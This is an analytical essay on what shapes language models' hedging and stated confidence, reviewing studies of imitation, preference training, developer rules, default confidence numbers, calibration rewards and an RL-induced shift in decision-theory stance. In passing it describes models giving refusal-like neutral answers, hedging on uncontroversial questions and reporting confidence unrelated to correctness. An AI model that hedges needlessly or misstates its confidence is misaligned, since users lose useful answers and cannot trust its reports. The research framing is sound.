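Experts often write cautiously about disputed matters, and a model that learns to predict their writing may pick up their caution. If so, a base model should already hedge when it writes like an expert, and should hedge more when continuing a journal article than an opinion column.

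The base model's advocacy in Tam's experiment shows that pretraining did not make it balanced by default. But this is only weak evidence against the idea that models learn to hedge by imitating experts, because "Medicare for All would" sounds more like the start of a campaign speech than of a journal article. A fairer test would prompt the model with the opening of an academic review of the same policy.

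Imitation during fine-tuning has a clearer effect. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two sets of example answers and tracked the models' stances on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. One set, WildChat, contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and 72.3% of its sampled answers on these topics were neutral. The other, Alpaca, consists of machine-written tasks, and 67% of its sampled answers supported the position in question.

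The models copied these tendencies. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the probability that Llama 3 3B would give a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised it by 0.01 and made supportive answers more likely instead. The two datasets differ in many other ways, but the changes are in the direction we would expect if the models were imitating their training data.

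However, the models in this experiment were copying a chatbot, not experts. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which Bhatia and colleagues describe as prone to neutral answers that resemble refusals. If companies train new models on text from older ones, the new models could learn to hedge even after the original cause of the hedging is gone.

### Rewards for balance and for confidence

Preference training could encourage hedging if balanced answers get higher average ratings than one-sided ones on topics that divide raters. Suppose raters score replies out of 10 and are evenly split over a policy. They give 8 to a reply that takes their side, 2 to one that takes the other side and 6 to a balanced one. A one-sided reply averages 5, so the balanced reply scores higher even though every rater prefers a reply that takes their side. Taking a side scores better only if more than two thirds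 of the raters agree with it.

Raters usually choose between two replies, which weakens this effect. If they compare the balanced reply with a one-sided one, half choose each and the two tie. The balanced reply wins only if some raters choose it over a reply that takes their own side.

This explanation predicts hedging on questions that divide raters, whether or not they divide experts. Few raters are likely to have strong feelings about Newcomb's problem, so models should readily take a side on it, and they do. Models should be more neutral about abortion. Readers also seem to like balance. When researchers told models to be neutral on political topics, American survey respondents found the answers less slanted, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

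Ordinary preference data did not make models more neutral in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments. After fine-tuning, they applied three methods of preference training using a popular dataset of rated answers. They tested abortion, immigration and climate change, and the probability of a neutral answer fell for every combination of method and topic, by between 0.05 and 0.24. They call the changes minimal, although 0.24 is more than half the increase that WildChat caused on immigration. The preferred and rejected answers in the dataset mostly took similar stances and differed in style, so they taught the models little about when to be neutral.

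Preference training can produce neutrality when the data reward it. For *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers generated ten replies to each prompt, half of them with an instruction to be neutral. Another model identified the neutral replies, and the researchers used these labels to train the original model to take no stance. Its replies were then neutral 45.4% of the time on one set of prompts and 96.1% on another. The researchers also report extremely undesirable side effects of never taking a stance. The experiment does not show that this happens in commercial models, whose preference data are mostly private.

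On questions with known answers, preference training seems to encourage confidence rather than hedging. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. The researchers made two copies of the same reply and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when raters had rejected the reply.

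Leng and colleagues also used common-sense questions to compare models before and after preference training. The models' confidence scores were spread over much of the scale before the training and were mostly near the top after it. When Leng and colleagues trained models themselves, standard preference training generally made stated confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right. Preference training may therefore compress confidence around a high number rather than a middling one.

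More recent reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. All five tended to score an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

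Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by removing the part of the reward models' activations that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones. The corrected models scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where they had not. The models apparently had some useful information about their own uncertainty, but their general bias against hedging had obscured it.

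The pressures towards balance and confidence could both exist if they apply mostly to different questions. Readers don't need a balanced view of the boiling point of water, but a confident opinion on abortion will annoy many of them. Both pressures could also affect the same reply, since "This is a deeply contested issue" avoids taking a side without expressing any doubt. But neither Leng and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues focused on contested questions, so this remains a hypothesis. A researcher could test it by attaching 60% and 90% to the same answer about AI and economic growth and comparing the scores that reward models give each version. If the 90% version usually scored higher, preference training would be an unlikely source of middling numbers.

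### Developers' rules

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should behave. A company can build this kind of guidance into training through example answers, instructions to raters or automated grading.

Such rules could affect confidence in different ways. A rule requiring balance on political topics would make a model take sides less often. A rule requiring calibrated uncertainty should raise the model's stated probability when the evidence is strong, and a rule against vague answers should reduce hedged wording. The economists' question about AI and growth has an empirical answer but political overtones, so a model could apply the balance rule where the calibration rule would fit better.

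If developers' rules cause hedging, it should appear mainly on the topics the rules cover, differ between companies, and change when a company revises its rules. Osman and colleagues suggest that the increase in neutral answers reflects developers' efforts, but they infer this from the answers themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also chose "Uncertain" far more often than Grok 4.1 on the economists' propositions, which fits this explanation because, as Tam notes, Grok's developer gave it a distinctive editorial voice. But the two companies also use different data and training methods, which could explain the gap without any written rule.

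Radharapu and colleagues found that models were neutral mainly on famous controversies, which also fits this explanation. But it fits the explanation about raters equally well, because a company's rules would probably mention the same topics that divide raters.

One of Tam's examples suggests that rules about politics do not fully explain the hedging. Given "The best way to cook a steak is", the base model began with instructions, while the chat model first called it "a matter of personal preference". Tam treats this prompt as a non-political control and considers the two replies similar, since both give ordinary cooking advice. But the chat model's opening is still a hedge, on a subject that rules about politics would not cover. The chat model may have learned to acknowledge different opinions whenever a question asks what is best.

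Hedging nearly disappeared when the prompt demanded a straight answer, so instructions in a prompt can change wording. To test how a written rule affects confidence, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same data, add the rule for only one, and ask both for probabilities on contested questions.

### Default numbers

A model may also give the same few confidence numbers out of habit. If so, those numbers should appear on unrelated tasks, including uncontroversial ones, and should be only weakly related to whether its answers are right.

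In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) found signs of this when seven models rated company executives' remarks in 1,946 calls with analysts. The models scored qualities such as sentiment and clarity and gave their confidence in each score. About 30% of the confidence figures were exactly 0.80. The models also didn't agree more when their confidence was high. The average correlation between two models' ratings was 0.52 overall and 0.48 on calls where both were at or above their own median confidence.

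A default answer can compress a model's confidence even if its other answers are accurate. Suppose a model reports 80% on a random 30% of questions, whatever the evidence, and matches the reference on the rest. The slope b from the first section is then 0.7, because only 70% of its answers move with the reference. Some of the 0.80 figures in Boustanifar and Mansouri's data may have been sensible estimates, so the default could have compressed confidence less there.

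Other models seem to avoid that part of the scale. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) tested Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 32 billion parameters, on 10,112 questions about cause and effect. The models never reported confidence below 60%, seemed to avoid numbers between 65% and 80%, and were generally as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. The prompt included an instruction to be more confident, which could explain the high figures but not obviously the gap. Vamosi and Forkert suggest that such numbers may be rare in the training data, or that the models have only a high and a low level of confidence internally and turn each into an arbitrary percentage.

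The favoured numbers therefore depend on the model and the task, and neither study gives reason to expect a default near 50%. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also points to a high default. It attributes much of the excess in stated confidence to a small group of internal components that do not respond to whether the answer is right. Adjusting only the ten most important components made confidence much better calibrated.

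Verbal labels can go wrong in a similar way. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models samples from a simulated forecast and had them choose one of seven labels, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually repeated the same label for the same forecast, but the order of the labels often didn't match the order of the probabilities. Giving the models the most likely value directly didn't solve the problem, so at least part of it lay in turning numbers into words. The scoring also penalised models for leaving labels unused, so a poor score could mean that a model put labels in the wrong order or used too narrow a range of them.

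### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Changing the reward during training is a more direct way to test what shapes a model's confidence. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems usually gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that this reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so it favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. But it also gives the model no reason to report its confidence accurately.

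Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the reward. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, then

reward = y − (q − y)²

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward works out as

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is a penalty that is zero only when the model reports q = p. The first term grows with p, so the model also earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 90% chance of being right, reporting 90% earns 0.81 on average and reporting 60% earns 0.72, so a model that habitually understated its confidence would lose reward.

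Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both rewards on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The table also shows averages for six other question sets. The ranking score is the same measure used in the earlier probe comparison, where guessing scores 0.5.

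| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Ranking, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other sets | Ranking, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, stated confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier score to the reward fixed much of this with almost no loss of accuracy. The benefit partly carried over to other questions, although a calibration error of 0.21 is still large.

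The exact shape of a confidence reward matters too. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* analyses one whose average, apart from a constant scale, is

(pk + 1) × ln(qk + 1) − qk

where k is a positive constant. This is also highest at q = p, but it falls more slowly when q is too high than when it is too low. With k = 10 and p = 60%, reporting 80% costs only about two thirds as much as reporting 40%. A reward with the opposite shape would be gentler on excess caution, and might leave a model underconfident if training stopped before it had fully learned to report p.

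Default confidence numbers can make this kind of training harder, because reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models whose confidence was concentrated on a few values produced too few others. Fine-tuning them to use a wider range before reinforcement learning improved calibration across 16 tests.

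A question about free will has no agreed answer y to put into the reward. A developer could use experts' opinions instead, but that would teach the model to predict the experts. If y came from a randomly chosen expert and 30 out of 50 said "yes", the model would score best on average by reporting 60%, however strong the evidence was. As explained earlier, the same split can justify any confidence from 50% to 98%, depending on how independent and reliable the experts are.

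Training on questions with known answers might still help indirectly, as it did on the other six question sets. For example, training on shorter-term economic forecasts could improve a model's answer to the economists' question about AI and growth. If the model's probabilities on contested questions then spread out, with strong cases rising and weak ones staying near 50%, a reporting habit would be a likely explanation for the earlier narrow range. If they stayed in the middle, that would be some evidence for the calibration reading, but it could also mean that the training had not carried over.

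### An unintended change of stance

Training can also change a model's answers to a philosophical question without rewarding any opinion on it. The blog post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, on stories where it had to choose whether to cooperate with a copy of itself or defect. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 point and the other gains 2.

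Evidential decision theory favours cooperating, because the model's choice is evidence about what its copy will do. Causal decision theory favours defecting, because neither copy can influence the other. The training method compared each attempt with others in the same group. If a share x of the attempts cooperate, the average scores are approximately

cooperating: x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1

defecting: 2x

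Defecting always scores one point more, so training reinforces it, even though all the copies would do better if they all cooperated.

The researchers then tested Kimi on 130 questions about decision theory. On 24 of them, its answer moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory. Only two answers moved the other way. In a separate test with an open-ended question, Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct.

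The researchers designed the training to produce this effect with few resources, and they have no good estimate of how large it would be in ordinary training. The result still makes it harder to treat a model's stance on Newcomb's problem as a judgement about the arguments alone, because practice at an apparently unrelated task could have shifted it. It is weaker evidence about hedging, since the counts show which theory Kimi chose and not how confident it was. But when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 runs before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards, so it did not simply become more evasive.
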